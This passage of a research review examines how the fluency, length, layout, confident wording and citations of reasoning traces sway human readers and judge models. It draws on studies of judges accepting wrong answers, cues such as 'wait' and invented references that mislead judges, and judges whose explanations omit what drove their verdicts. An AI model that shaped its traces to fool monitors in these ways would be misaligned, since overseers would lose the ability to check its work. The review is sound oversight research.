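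It is also unclear how much raw traces tire people. Fernandes and colleagues found no difference in workload between their groups, although about 10% of the full-trace group described the traces as a burden and one person called the responses "so incredibly long". This may conflict with the results of Bhambri and colleagues because their participants had to read a trace closely enough to rate it, while participants in the Fernandes study had a problem to solve and could skim the trace and wait for the answer. About 35% of the full-trace group said they relied on the AI as their main source of answers, compared with 27.5% of the summary group. Perhaps a very long trace makes readers check less without making them trust less, which would be a bad combination in a monitor. But this is a guess, because the two groups used different models.

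### Longer explanations

Among tidy explanations, longer ones make people more confident in the answer. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) showed this by varying the length of an explanation while keeping the answer the same. In this experiment, 179 people estimated how likely it was that GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o, all older models, had answered a question correctly. Long explanations typically had 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones had 24 to 34. The briefest version, about nine words long, gave only the answer and a statement of how sure the model was.

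People were more confident in answers with long explanations than in those with short ones, and least confident when they saw no reasons. The Bayes factor for long against short explanations was 25, meaning the data were 25 times as likely if length mattered as if it did not. But the extra text did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues measured this as the chance that a person rated a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is guesswork. That chance was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when people saw only the answer and the statement of confidence.

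The long explanations also gave more reasons, and it made sense for people to consider them. But the answer was equally likely to be right whichever version they saw, so they had no good reason to become more confident in general. Useful reasons would have raised confidence mainly in the right answers.

The models' fluent explanations conveyed little of their uncertainty to readers. In a separate experiment with ordinary explanations, the probabilities that the models assigned to their answers separated right answers from wrong ones with a score of about 0.75 to 0.78, while people reading the explanations scored about 0.59 to 0.60.

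People may take a trace's length partly as a sign of effort. *Watching AI Think* (2026) studied people who brought a personal problem to a chatbot that displayed either some "thinking" or none. The displayed text consisted of remarks about being supportive or drawing on expertise, with little resembling step-by-step reasoning. It still changed how warm, empathetic and competent the chatbot seemed, and people who saw no thinking felt it had made little effort. If the presence of such text suggests care, even someone who barely reads a long trace could give it credit.

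A trace of several thousand words may not be more convincing than one of a hundred. Steyvers and colleagues tested only short texts, and readers in the study by Fernandes and colleagues trusted the full traces no more than the summaries. Confidence may rise with length, then level off as reading becomes a chore. No experiment covered here gradually lengthened the same trace to find out where that happens.

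### Layout

A trace can also look more organised without being easier to check. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) had GPT-5 solve problems in six formats. Each of the 50 participants, recruited through announcements in university classes, saw all six formats. The model's final answers were always correct, but for one part of the study the researchers planted one wrong calculation or false premise in some of the traces and asked participants to find it.

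| Format | Preferred overall | False alarms on sound traces | Planted error located | Willingness to rely on it, from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 6% | 12.5% | 60.0% | 3.32 |
| Plain step-by-step trace | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% | 4.04 |
| Most common result of several attempts | 0% | 12.5% | 73.2% | 3.37 |
| Plan, then solution | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% | 3.88 |
| Series of smaller problems | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% | 3.52 |
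| Reusable template | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% | 3.54 |

Most people preferred traces that gave a plan followed by a solution, but this format was one of the worst for finding errors. People located the planted error in 57.1% of these traces, compared with 95.5% of the plain ones. A heading such as "plan" may reassure readers that the model has an overall method, but they still have to check whether each later step is right.

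People located errors almost as well with the format that breaks a problem into smaller ones as with the plain format. The smaller-problems format also produced the most false alarms, at 20.8%, even though people most often chose it as the best format for critical evaluation. Lim and colleagues treat this as a serious mismatch between what people prefer and what helps them, but the evidence for it is thin. Each person looked for errors in only one problem, so each rate comes from roughly two dozen judgements, and the gap in false alarms between the smaller-problems format and the plain one amounts to about three people. The 38-point gap in locating errors between the plan format and the plain one is much harder to attribute to chance.

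People were most willing to rely on the plain format, and they were also best at finding errors in it, so appearances did not entirely mislead them. GPT-5 wrote a new solution for each format, so the formats differed in wording, length and detail as well as layout. The study therefore cannot show that headings or plans alone caused the differences.

### Persuasive and confident wording

Two larger experiments come closer to varying only the wording. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o predicted whether a student would pass a class or whether a person earned more than a certain amount. The 320 participants saw the prediction either alone or with a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation. The explanations were similar in length and difficulty.

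None of the explanations, whether neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive, changed how accurate people's decisions were. People followed the AI significantly more often when they saw a neutral explanation than when they saw only a prediction. Mild persuasion had a similar but less certain effect. Extreme persuasion had no clear effect, perhaps because the exaggerated language put people off, and it also slowed their decisions. An exploratory analysis suggested that much of the added reliance was on wrong predictions. The wording that most effectively increased reliance was therefore plain and not overtly persuasive, as reasoning traces often are.

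Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, controlled the content more tightly. They showed 800 people one explanation each of a model's moral judgement about a picture and a short text. Some explanations were sound, and the researchers gave others a missing step, a contradiction or an invented detail. They then made some explanations hedged, by adding "might" and "perhaps", and others confident, by adding "definitely" and "it is evident that". The share of people who said the reasoning contained an error was 50.4% for the hedged versions, 47.0% for the original wording and 40.5% for the confident versions.

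Confident wording made people less likely to report an error, but it left their agreement with the verdict and their stated trust in the model almost unchanged. A survey that asked people only how much they trusted the model would have missed the effect. A difference in trust appeared only when Park and colleagues separated people who noticed a flaw from those who missed it. People who noticed one rated their trust at 1.99 out of 7, while those who missed it rated theirs at 3.12, close to the 3.23 for sound explanations.

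It is less certain that confident wording made people worse at telling sound reasoning from flawed reasoning. People reported errors in 15.5% of the sound explanations and, on average, in about 58% of the flawed ones. The figures for the three kinds of wording are all well below 58%, so they appear to combine sound and flawed explanations. If confident wording also led people to report fewer errors in the sound explanations, they may just have become more lenient. Hedges are also part of what the text says, so it is sensible for a reader to look harder at a step marked "perhaps".

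Missing steps were the hardest flaw to notice. People reported an error in 39.4% of explanations with a missing step, compared with 69.0% of those with a contradiction and 66.3% of those with an invented detail. Missing steps were also the most common flaw in explanations that six models wrote for similar scenarios. This matters especially for summaries, which leave things out by design. A summary can read more smoothly than the original trace because it omits an awkward step, and its reader can't see the omission.

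### Do people mistake readable traces for faithful ones?

The evidence on perceived faithfulness is indirect, because none of these experiments changed only the polish of a trace and then asked people how well it reflected what drove the model. Several studies still point in the same direction.

Bhambri and colleagues asked people whether the reasoning had helped them understand why the model reached its conclusion. Traces that a program had assembled from the relevant facts scored highest, at 4.86 out of 5. These traces were clear and correct, but they did not record any language model's reasoning. Summaries scored 4.53, and the raw traces scored lowest.

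Palod and colleagues found something similar. In 83% of cases, readers said that the later justification had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer, compared with 64% for summaries and 56.5% for raw traces. But DeepSeek-V3 wrote those justifications for answers that DeepSeek-R1 had produced. The ratings show that a feeling of understanding is poor evidence of faithfulness, as Jacovi and Goldberg warned. R1's raw traces may not have been faithful either, so people did not necessarily prefer a less faithful account to a more faithful one.

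In an earlier experiment by Sharma and colleagues, people who saw one response at a time found genuine and unfaithful explanations equally trustworthy, according to Palod and colleagues. People may need something to compare an explanation with before they can notice that it is unfaithful, and a monitor reading a single trace usually has no such comparison.

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) used a behavioural test instead of ratings. If an explanation shows what drives a model, a reader should be able to predict from it how the model will answer altered versions of the question. Trace D would fail this test, because a reader who believed its arithmetic would not expect the answer to change if the note the model had copied were changed.

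In the study, 28 people predicted how GPT-4 would answer follow-up questions, with and without its explanations. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5 with the explanations, while their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. The same people took part in both phases, so practice may account for some of the added confidence. The study also used ordinary explanations and didn't compare them with rougher versions, so it shows the effect of having an explanation, not the effect of polishing it.

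## Are judge models swayed by the reasoning attached to an answer?

Judge models are easier to test than people because a researcher can show the same judge an answer with and without its trace, and the first showing will not affect the second. Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) did this with ten judge models in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*. The results differ considerably between weak and strong judges, and between traces from weak and strong models.

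### The same answers with and without a trace

In the main experiment, Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model, answered 500 short factual questions from the Natural Questions collection and got only 23.2% right. Each judge was given the question and the answer, with or without Qwen3-8B's trace, and had to output "certain" if it was sure the answer was correct and "uncertain" if not. It could output nothing else, so it could not reason before ruling.

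When Qwen3-8B itself was the judge, the trace raised its pass rate (the share of all answers it accepted) from 57.8% to 88.0%. The trace lowered the pass rate of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a much stronger model, from 43.0% to 18.8%. Tu and colleagues conclude that traces easily sway weak judges, while strong judges can use them as evidence.

Pass rates do not show which answers a judge accepted. The paper also reports "overconfidence", but this is the number of wrong answers accepted as a share of all answers, so it understates how often a judge passes a wrong one. Dividing by the share of answers that were wrong gives the false acceptance rate. For Qwen3-8B with the trace:

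false acceptance rate = 65.8% / 76.8% ≈ 86%

The table below shows the same conversion for four of the judges. The acceptance rates, sensitivity (d′) and criterion (c) are new calculations from the paper's published figures.

| Judge | Trace shown | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | No | 84% | 50% | 1.02 | −0.50 |
| Qwen3-8B | Yes | 96% | 86% | 0.65 | −1.39 |
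| GPT-4o | No | 89% | 30% | 1.73 | −0.35 |
| GPT-4o | Yes | 83% | 29% | 1.51 | −0.19 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | No | 91% | 45% | 1.49 | −0.62 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Yes | 75% | 23% | 1.40 | 0.03 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | No | 91% | 29% | 1.88 | −0.37 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Yes | 56% | 8% | 1.59 | 0.64 |

Seeing the trace made Qwen3-8B much more lenient and Claude much stricter. Claude's verdicts were correct 84.0% of the time with the trace and 75.8% without it, mainly because Claude rejected more answers and most of the answers were wrong. Rejecting every answer would have been correct 76.8% of the time. The trace also raised the share of right answers that Claude rejected from 9% to 44%. If half the answers had been right, the trace would have lowered Claude's accuracy from about 81% to 74%, assuming the same acceptance rates for right and wrong answers.

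Sensitivity fell for all four judges in the table and, by the same calculation, for the other six. No single fall is conclusive, because only 116 of the 500 answers were right and each value of d′ has a standard error of about 0.2. The criterion changed by much more than that for both Qwen3-8B and Claude. At the least, the traces did not help these judges tell right answers from wrong ones. Raw traces did help people do so in the study by Palod and colleagues, perhaps because those readers knew so little beforehand that they could learn something even from a flawed trace.

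Claude's strictness may come from judging the trace instead of the answer. A small model may get a fact right but surround it with invented detail, and a judge that detects the inventions may reject the correct answer. Tu and colleagues similarly argue that although good reasoning often implies a correct answer, an answer can be correct even when the reasoning is bad. A judge of this kind would reject Trace B's correct answer of £8 because of the two slips in its reasoning.

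Weak judges have the opposite problem. Tu and colleagues suggest that a trace can mislead them by staying coherent after an early mistake. In one example, Qwen3-8B was asked who the girl is in the video for Green Day's song "21 Guns". It put the song on the wrong album, then built a consistent story about a fan and gave the wrong name. A judge that doesn't know the answer would find little to object to in such a trace.

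### Does it matter what the question is?

The trace led Qwen3-8B to accept more wrong answers even in mathematics, where traces might be more useful because a judge can check the steps without knowing obscure facts. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, it passed 26 of the 30 wrong answers with the trace and 12 without it. Its agreement with the truth still rose from 75.2% to 94.6%, because 94% of the answers were right and it accepted almost every answer when it saw the trace.

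Tu and colleagues tested judges on a balanced sample of 70 right and 70 wrong answers to harder, competition-style problems. Qwen3-8B accepted 53% of the wrong answers without the trace and 84% with it. GPT-4o was far more accurate, but it still went from accepting one wrong answer to accepting six. Llama-3.1-8B, which the paper classifies as a weak judge, improved with the trace. It accepted 97% of the right answers, up from 80%, and slightly fewer of the wrong ones. A trace can therefore help even a small judge when its steps can be checked, although this is only one encouraging case, with 70 answers of each kind.

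The effect also varies between samples of the same kind of question. In a second run on Natural Questions, 36.6% of Qwen3-8B's answers were right, and adding the trace raised the share of answers that the same model passed as a judge only from 53.7% to 61.7%. Its sensitivity rose slightly, from about 0.82 to 1.03. It is unclear why the two runs differ so much, and the 30-point rise in the first may not be typical.

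The second run also tested whether models favour their own reasoning. Qwen3-8B gave an answer and then immediately judged it as its own. It accepted 61.4% of these answers, almost the same share as when it read its trace as an outside judge. Tu and colleagues conclude that the presence of the reasoning matters regardless of the judge.

### Traces from a stronger model

Strong judges resisted the traces from Qwen3-8B, but those traces were an easy test. Tu and colleagues repeated the experiment with answers and traces from larger Qwen models and from DeepSeek-V3.1, the most accurate of the four models. The table shows the share of wrong Natural Questions answers that two of the judges accepted, again converted from the published figures.

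| Model that wrote the answer and trace | Qwen3-8B as judge: no trace | Qwen3-8B as judge: with trace | GPT-4o as judge: no trace | GPT-4o as judge: with trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50% | 86% | 30% | 29% |
| Qwen3-14B | 51% | 88% | 29% | 37% |
| Qwen3-32B | 57% | 91% | 32% | 38% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 23% | 91% | 17% | 87% |

Qwen3-8B was a poor judge of wrong answers whenever it saw a trace. The smallest model's traces did not affect GPT-4o, and those of the next two affected it only slightly, but with DeepSeek's traces it accepted almost nine in ten wrong answers. All six judges that Tu and colleagues tried on DeepSeek's traces had higher pass rates with the trace than without. DeepSeek-V3.1's own rate rose from 46.0% to 95.8%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 48.8% to 69.8%.

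Claude accepted 63% of the wrong answers with DeepSeek's traces, up from 12%, while its acceptance of right answers fell from 92% to 78%. Its sensitivity dropped from about 2.6 to 0.4, so it became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more lenient. This makes it an example of the confused monitor described earlier. The drop is far too large to be sampling error.

Without the trace, GPT-4o and Claude rejected more than four-fifths of DeepSeek's wrong answers, so the trace misled them. Tu and colleagues suspect that DeepSeek's traces mislead judges because they look plausible and well structured even when the answer is wrong. That would fit fluency bias, but the team did not measure how polished the traces were. A stronger model may also supply more detailed and believable false facts, which is a difference in content, not fluency. Separating these explanations would require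 running the rough-versus-polished test on DeepSeek's traces.

DeepSeek's traces also raised every judge's pass rate on GSM8K, but 95.6% of the answers there were right. Claude's agreement with the truth rose from 58.6% to 87.6%, largely because it stopped rejecting correct answers. A persuasive trace therefore helps when the model is nearly always right, but the same leniency leads judges to accept more wrong answers on questions the model often gets wrong.

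### Is fluency the cause?

Tu and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of fluency by disrupting it. They inserted four true but irrelevant facts at either the beginning or the end of traces by Qwen3-8B. Two of the facts were that the Earth orbits the Sun once every 365 days and that an adult skeleton typically has 206 bones. This experiment used a different sample of questions, and 44.8% of the answers were correct.

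| Judge | Pass rate with original trace | Facts at the beginning | Facts at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 91.0% | 61.0% | 86.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 85.0% | 74.8% | 88.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97.2% | 92.8% | 95.4% |
| GPT-4o | 48.6% | 18.4% | 39.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 24.4% | 1.0% | 1.8% |

Pass rates fell for almost every judge, and usually fell further when the inserted facts came first. Tu and colleagues conclude that the natural fluency of a trace is a key factor in misleading judges. But the inserted sentences are grammatical and easy to read, and the wording of the rest of the trace stays the same. The insertion makes the trace less relevant and less coherent, and it adds claims, so it is not a change of style in the sense used here. A reader who asks who appears in a music video and gets a trace that opens with the boiling point of water has good reason to wonder whether something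 has gone wrong.

The disruption also didn't make judges better at telling right answers from wrong ones. DeepSeek-V3.1 accepted 1% of the answers when the facts came first, so it must have rejected nearly all of the right ones too. Apparently, an odd opening makes judges less likely to accept anything that follows.

Replacing the true facts with false ones had less consistent effects. With facts at the beginning, Qwen3-8B's pass rate fell further, from 61.0% to 47.6%, but GPT-4o's rose from 18.4% to 23.4%. For both judges, most of the change came from adding irrelevant sentences at all, whether true or false. These additions lengthened the traces but made judges less likely to accept them, which counts against the simple explanation that judges accept whatever is longer.

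Experiments that change only the wording find smaller effects. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) tested judges of web agents and found that style alone typically raised the false acceptance rate by 5 to 10 percentage points, much less than false claims about progress did.

Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, had five small open models compare two summaries of the same document. To keep the content constant, they mostly used two paraphrases with the same meaning, written by the same model. They either padded one summary with redundant text or made its tone more assertive without changing the facts. Either change shifted 4 to 11 percentage points of the verdicts towards the altered summary, depending on the judge. This is close to a pure test of style, though it used summaries, not reasoning traces, and the paper gives no confidence intervals. The results suggest that length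 and confident wording each have some effect on small judges, but a much smaller one than the 70-point rise in false acceptances that DeepSeek's traces produced in GPT-4o.

### Empty signs of reflection

Reasoning models often write phrases such as "wait" or "let me think", which could make a text look carefully considered even when no thinking follows. In *Towards Evaluating Fake Reasoning Bias in Language Models*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark called THEATER to test for this effect in 17 models, both reasoning and standard. Each model acted as a judge and chose the better of two options. In one set of tests, the researchers put an empty phrase between the options: a repeated "wait", the sentence "Let me think", or a remark that introduced second thoughts.

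Wang and colleagues report that these phrases reduced accuracy by up to 15% on the most vulnerable datasets, though the average drops were smaller. The worst affected dataset was Truthy-DPO, which pairs a preferred response with a less accurate one. Standard models chose correctly 65% of the time without a phrase and 54% to 57% of the time with one. Reasoning models fell from 63% to between 56% and 58%. The paper's summary gives average drops of 14 and 10 points for this dataset, but the accuracies it lists for each phrase imply drops of about 9 and 6. On history, psychology and mathematics questions, the average drop was 2 or 3 points.

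Even the smaller figures are hard to interpret because the wrong option always came second, directly after the phrase. If the phrase simply nudges judges towards whatever comes next, it would have raised accuracy in an equal number of tests with the right option second. That would be a shift in criterion, with no loss of sensitivity. Some of the phrases also carry a meaning that could affect the judgment. "However, on the second thought", placed after the first option, reads as though the writer has changed their mind about it, and a judge could reasonably take that as a comment on the option's quality.

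Wang and colleagues also conclude that standard models withstand such cues better than reasoning models do, but their results are mixed. Reasoning models changed their verdicts more often, yet even by the paper's summary figures, their average accuracy fell no further than that of standard models on seven of the eight datasets. Results also varied between models in a small preliminary test of the phrase "let me think". On 100 history questions, accuracy fell by 10 points for o1-mini and by one for GPT-4o, and rose by four for DeepSeek-R1.

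A second set of tests is better controlled, because Wang and colleagues varied which option came first. After both options, they added text arguing for the wrong one: a brief endorsement, a short argument in several steps, or a reflection that first favoured the right option and then switched to the wrong one. The table gives average accuracy on the two datasets with full results in the paper.

| Text in favour of the wrong option | Truthy-DPO, standard models | Truthy-DPO, reasoning models | Chemistry, standard models | Chemistry, reasoning models |
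|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief endorsement | 49% | 44% | 42% | 55% |
| Argument in steps | 60% | 60% | 43% | 59% |
| Reflection | 56% | 53% | 39% | 58% |

On Truthy-DPO, the brief endorsement did clearly more harm than either of the more elaborate texts. If judges were responding to the amount of apparent reasoning, the elaborate texts should have done more harm, so this result counts against length as the cause. On the chemistry questions, the three texts had similar effects, though the reflection did slightly more harm than the endorsement for standard models.

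The endorsements differed from the longer texts in content as well as length. They typically appealed to experts or common knowledge, as in "Many experts agree that" the wrong option is right. Such a claim gives a judge nothing to check, whereas the longer texts offered weak arguments that a judge could examine and reject. The "elaborate" argument was also only two to four sentences long, so the test has little bearing on traces that run to thousands of words. Warnings in the prompt helped on chemistry but did little for Truthy-DPO.

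### False references and rich formatting

References can also make an answer seem authoritative. Chen and colleagues (2024) compared human and model judges in *Humans or LLMs as the Judge?*. According to Tapwal and colleagues' summary, the study exposed weaknesses to signs of authority and to attractive formatting, or "beauty bias". Judge models have improved a great deal since then, but newer tests suggest that they now ignore formatting much better than references.

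Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, tested three recent models on pairs of answers, one right and one wrong. In each test the wrong answer had a superficial advantage. In the first, it cited invented studies and institutions while the right answer cited nothing. In the second, it used assertive wording while the right answer hedged. In the third, it had headings and typeset equations while the right answer was plain text. A fourth test, from earlier work, measures preference for longer answers. The table shows how often each judge picked the right answer, where guessing would give 50%.

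| Judge | Invented references | Assertive wording | Rich formatting | Longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.8% | 99.0% | 97.6% | 94.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 71.2% | 92.4% | 95.2% | 95.0% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 51.0% | 92.8% | 91.2% | 76.4% |

Invented references misled all three judges by far the most, and reduced Gemma 4 to chance accuracy. Yin and colleagues did not report how the judges did on the same pairs without the added features, so we can't tell exactly how many of these errors the references caused. The column for assertive wording offers a rough substitute. Both tests drew on the same set of factual questions, and Claude Opus 4.6 got 99% of the pairs right when the wrong answer was merely assertive. It evidently knew most of the answers, so the references probably caused most of its errors in the first column.

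The judges may have done well on the formatting test partly because the questions were easy. Yin and colleagues built the test from school-level mathematics problems, which all three models could probably solve themselves. A judge that can solve a problem does not need to rely on appearances, so these results do not show how much formatting would matter on problems too hard for the judge.

A reference is also a claim that evidence exists, and in ordinary life claims with sources are more likely to be true than claims without them. A judge that can't look up the source has to decide how much to trust it. Errors from trusting references are therefore failures to check groundedness, and they would remain even if every trace were written in the same flat style.

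References can also affect models in ways other than making a claim more believable. *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (Khurana, RN and Kumar, 2026) tested seven models on true and false claims with real citations, fabricated citations or none. Both kinds of citation raised hallucination rates compared with no citation. The increase was largest, at 3 to 22 percentage points, when a fabricated citation accompanied a true claim. If citations only made models more trusting, they should have done the least harm when attached to true claims. The prestige of the publication made almost no difference.

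People have a similar weakness in at least some settings. *Search Arena* (2025) analysed which of two answers people preferred when both came from models with access to web search. People tended to prefer answers with more citations, and irrelevant citations predicted their choices nearly as strongly as citations that supported the claim (coefficients of 0.27 and 0.29). Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect.

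*SciArena* (2025), a platform for questions about the scientific literature, found more reassuring results. Its users clearly preferred citations that were relevant and attached to the right claim, and answer length swayed them less than half as much as it swayed people in Search Arena. Perhaps people who ask about research papers are more inclined to check the references. Both projects studied answers as models had written them, so answers with more citations may also have been better in other ways.

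### What judges leave out of their explanations

Judge models can usually give reasons for their verdicts, but the evidence so far suggests that checking those reasons would seldom reveal bias.

*The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash compare pairs of human-written texts, which were explanations of factual questions or short stories. The researchers attached invented labels to the texts, such as "written by a human expert in the field" or a date of 1950 or 2025, then swapped the labels and asked again. With factual explanations, GPT-4o chose the first text 72% of the time when its label gave the later date and 42% of the time when its label gave the earlier one. The texts had not changed, so the labels must have decided at least 30% of the verdicts. Neither model ever mentioned a label when explaining its choices, and both cited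 qualities such as clarity, fluency and completeness instead.

*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with six judges, found the same pattern with some exceptions. Date labels shifted Claude 3 Haiku's choices between stories by 71 percentage points, but its explanations never mentioned them. On factual questions, however, Gemma 3 mentioned the date in 46% of its explanations and Qwen3-235B in 57%, though the date labels still shifted their verdicts by 37 and 32 points. When the labels instead described the author of an answer as educated or uneducated, the two models mentioned this in 58% and 76% of their explanations. With stories, both models almost never mentioned the date, although it still affected their choices.

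When a judge model's explanation mentions a factor, that is also not good evidence that the factor influenced its verdict. Qwen3-235B referred to authors' supposed ethnicity in 46% of its explanations of factual verdicts, but swapping the ethnicity labels changed its choices by only 3 points. Its explanations were therefore an unreliable guide to both what influenced its choices and what did not.

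These experiments used labels, which are not part of a text's style. A date may even be relevant to a factual question, since an explanation from 1950 could be out of date. The best evidence on style comes from Tapwal and colleagues, who also examined judges' explanations after one of two equivalent summaries was padded or made more assertive. The explanations echoed the change in 30% to 55% of cases for padding and 48% to 67% for an assertive tone. For example, a judge may praise a padded summary for its detail. This is harder to recognise as bias than an explanation that doesn't mention the change, because detail is a legitimate reason to prefer a summary and only someone who knew the extra text was redundant would object.

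The answer format may explain some of the judges' silence. Marioriyad and colleagues asked the judges for a verdict first and then a brief reason. A judge that reasons before giving its verdict may reveal more. In one example from Wang and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 had to choose between two possible chatbot replies to a request for the best restaurant nearby. The researchers had added a sentence claiming that many experts preferred the first. R1 began its trace by mentioning the experts' preference and wrote that it needed to reason through the question itself. It then chose the first reply, adding that the experts probably preferred it for being "solution-oriented".

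## Why do judge models favour fluent text, and does training make traces more convincing?

A fluent trace could mislead a judge model because the judge favours certain kinds of text, or because the model that wrote the trace has learned to produce what judges favour. Research on judges has focused on how predictable and how long a text is, while research on the models that write the text has examined the effects of training that rewards approval.

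### Perplexity

Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text. Before each token (a word or part of a word), a language model gives every possible next token a probability. Researchers take the probabilities of the tokens that really came next and combine them:

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

A perplexity of 4 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. The table gives invented probabilities for three ways a model might continue the text "Four pens at £3 each", counting each word as one token.

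| Continuation | Probability of each word | Product | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| come to £12 | 1/16, 1/2, 1/2 | 1/64 | 4 |
| amount to £12 | 1/128, 1/2, 1/2 | 1/512 | 8 |
| come to £14 | 1/16, 1/2, 1/16 | 1/512 | 8 |

Replacing "come" with the rarer "amount" doubles the perplexity without changing the meaning. The error in trace B, £14 instead of £12, also doubles it, because a model that can do the sum assigns £12 a higher probability. Perplexity therefore reflects both style and content, so a judge that favours low-perplexity text may be responding to either.

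### Do judges prefer predictable text?

Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024), in *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, compared GPT-4's ratings of 1,600 news summaries with those of human experts. They grouped the summaries by rating and calculated the average perplexity of each group.

| Quality rated | GPT-4, rated 2 | GPT-4, rated 5 | Experts, rated 2 | Experts, rated 5 |
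|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 8.15 | 5.34 | 6.80 | 6.36 |
| Relevance | 7.53 | 5.51 | 7.14 | 6.26 |
| Agreement with the article | 7.61 | 6.06 | 7.42 | 6.43 |
| Fluency | 7.45 | 6.01 | 7.71 | 6.39 |

Both GPT-4 and the experts rated more predictable summaries higher, and for fluency they did so to almost the same degree. They differed mainly on coherence and relevance, for which GPT-4 rated more predictable summaries much higher and the experts rated them only slightly higher. GPT-4 also gave higher coherence ratings when the original news article was more predictable, but the experts did not.

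These are correlations, and Stureborg and colleagues had to calculate perplexity with an older GPT-3 model instead of GPT-4. But the comparison with experts makes it less likely that the predictable summaries were simply better.

In *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024) used predictability to explain why some judges favour their own writing. They had eight models judge pairs of chatbot answers that people had already voted on. When people preferred GPT-4's answer to another chatbot's, GPT-4 agreed with them 94.5% of the time. When people preferred the other chatbot's answer, GPT-4 agreed only 42.5% of the time.

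Wataoka and colleagues then measured how predictable each answer was to six of the judges. Most of the six tended to choose the more predictable answer, and four did so more strongly than the human voters. Several Llama models tested later also had a stronger preference for predictable answers than the voters did. For most judges, the preference changed little when the judge had written one of the two answers. Models' own answers were also more predictable to them than other models' answers, so Wataoka and colleagues concluded that self-preference is really a preference for familiar text.

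However, they could not obtain perplexities for GPT-4, the judge with the strongest self-preference. One of their examples suggests another cause. A user asked for a list of blue items. GPT-4 first explained that it could not see the user's surroundings, while GPT-3.5 just gave a list. People preferred GPT-3.5's list, but GPT-4 preferred its own answer, perhaps because the disclaimer matched a policy it had learned.

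### Is predictability the whole explanation?

Later studies suggest that it is not. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) had judges decide whether pieces of code would pass particular tests, so every verdict had a known right answer. They divided the rate at which each judge wrongly passed its own failing code by the rate for failing code from unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. GPT-5 wrongly passed 38% of its own failures and 1.9% of the others, a ratio of about 20. Part of this difference may arise because a model that overlooks a bug when writing code can overlook it again when judging.

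For nine judges with public weights, Pombal and colleagues looked only at the quarter of outputs that each judge found most predictable. If predictability fully explained the effect, the ratio in this group should have been close to 1. It was 1.48 for code (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.61), 1.03 for medical conversations and 0.94 for instruction-following tasks. But a quarter of all outputs is a broad group, and the judge's own outputs may still have been the most predictable in it, so this is only moderate evidence against the familiarity account.

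*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) raises a stronger objection by showing that labels naming a text's author can change a judge's score while the text stays the same. Familiarity with the wording cannot explain this effect.

Predictability also leaves most of the variation in judges' preferences unexplained. In *Fairness or Fluency?*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) asked judges to choose between right and wrong answers to multiple-choice questions, written in English or another language. For the judge M-Prometheus-14B, the correlation between preference and perplexity was about −0.3 to −0.4, so differences in perplexity accounted for only 9% to 16% of the variation. Even at equal perplexity, the judge favoured an English answer more when the other answer was in Chinese than when both were in English.

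Zhou and colleagues removed most differences of style before they measured perplexity. They had GPT-4.1 rewrite both answers in the judge's usual style, and counted only the tokens that carried the answer. Their correlation therefore reflects predictable content more than predictable wording.

No experiment has yet changed only a trace's wording to make it more or less predictable to a judge, then compared the verdicts. The existing evidence therefore supports a link between predictability and approval, but not a precise estimate of how much predictable wording increases approval.

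### How far this resembles human fluency

Judge models and people both tend to favour what is familiar, and both have some reason to. A model trained on mostly sensible text will usually find true claims and valid steps more predictable than false or invalid ones. Wataoka and colleagues add that high-perplexity text probably comes from subjects the judge understands less well. A judge that knows nothing else about an answer may do better by relying on predictability than by guessing, just as a person may by trusting a familiar statement.

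The leading explanation of fluency effects in people is that they misread a feeling of ease, and a language model has no such feeling. A standard model also does the same amount of computation for each token, however predictable it is, whereas people read difficult text more slowly. Researchers calculate perplexity from the model's probabilities, and training could link high probability to high scores without the model experiencing anything like ease.

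The difference affects which remedies are likely to work. People can discount reading difficulty when its cause is obviously irrelevant, such as a printer low on toner, but it is unclear whether a judge model can do anything similar. Zhou and colleagues told their judges to ignore the language of an answer, but most still favoured English when the question was in English.

### Longer answers

Judges may also favour longer answers. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Justice or Prejudice?*, define verbosity bias as a preference for longer answers even when they are less clear, less accurate or of lower quality. To test for it, they had a model lengthen one of two answers and checked whether the judge changed its verdict. *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) summarises earlier work in which judges preferred wordier answers to shorter ones of similar quality.

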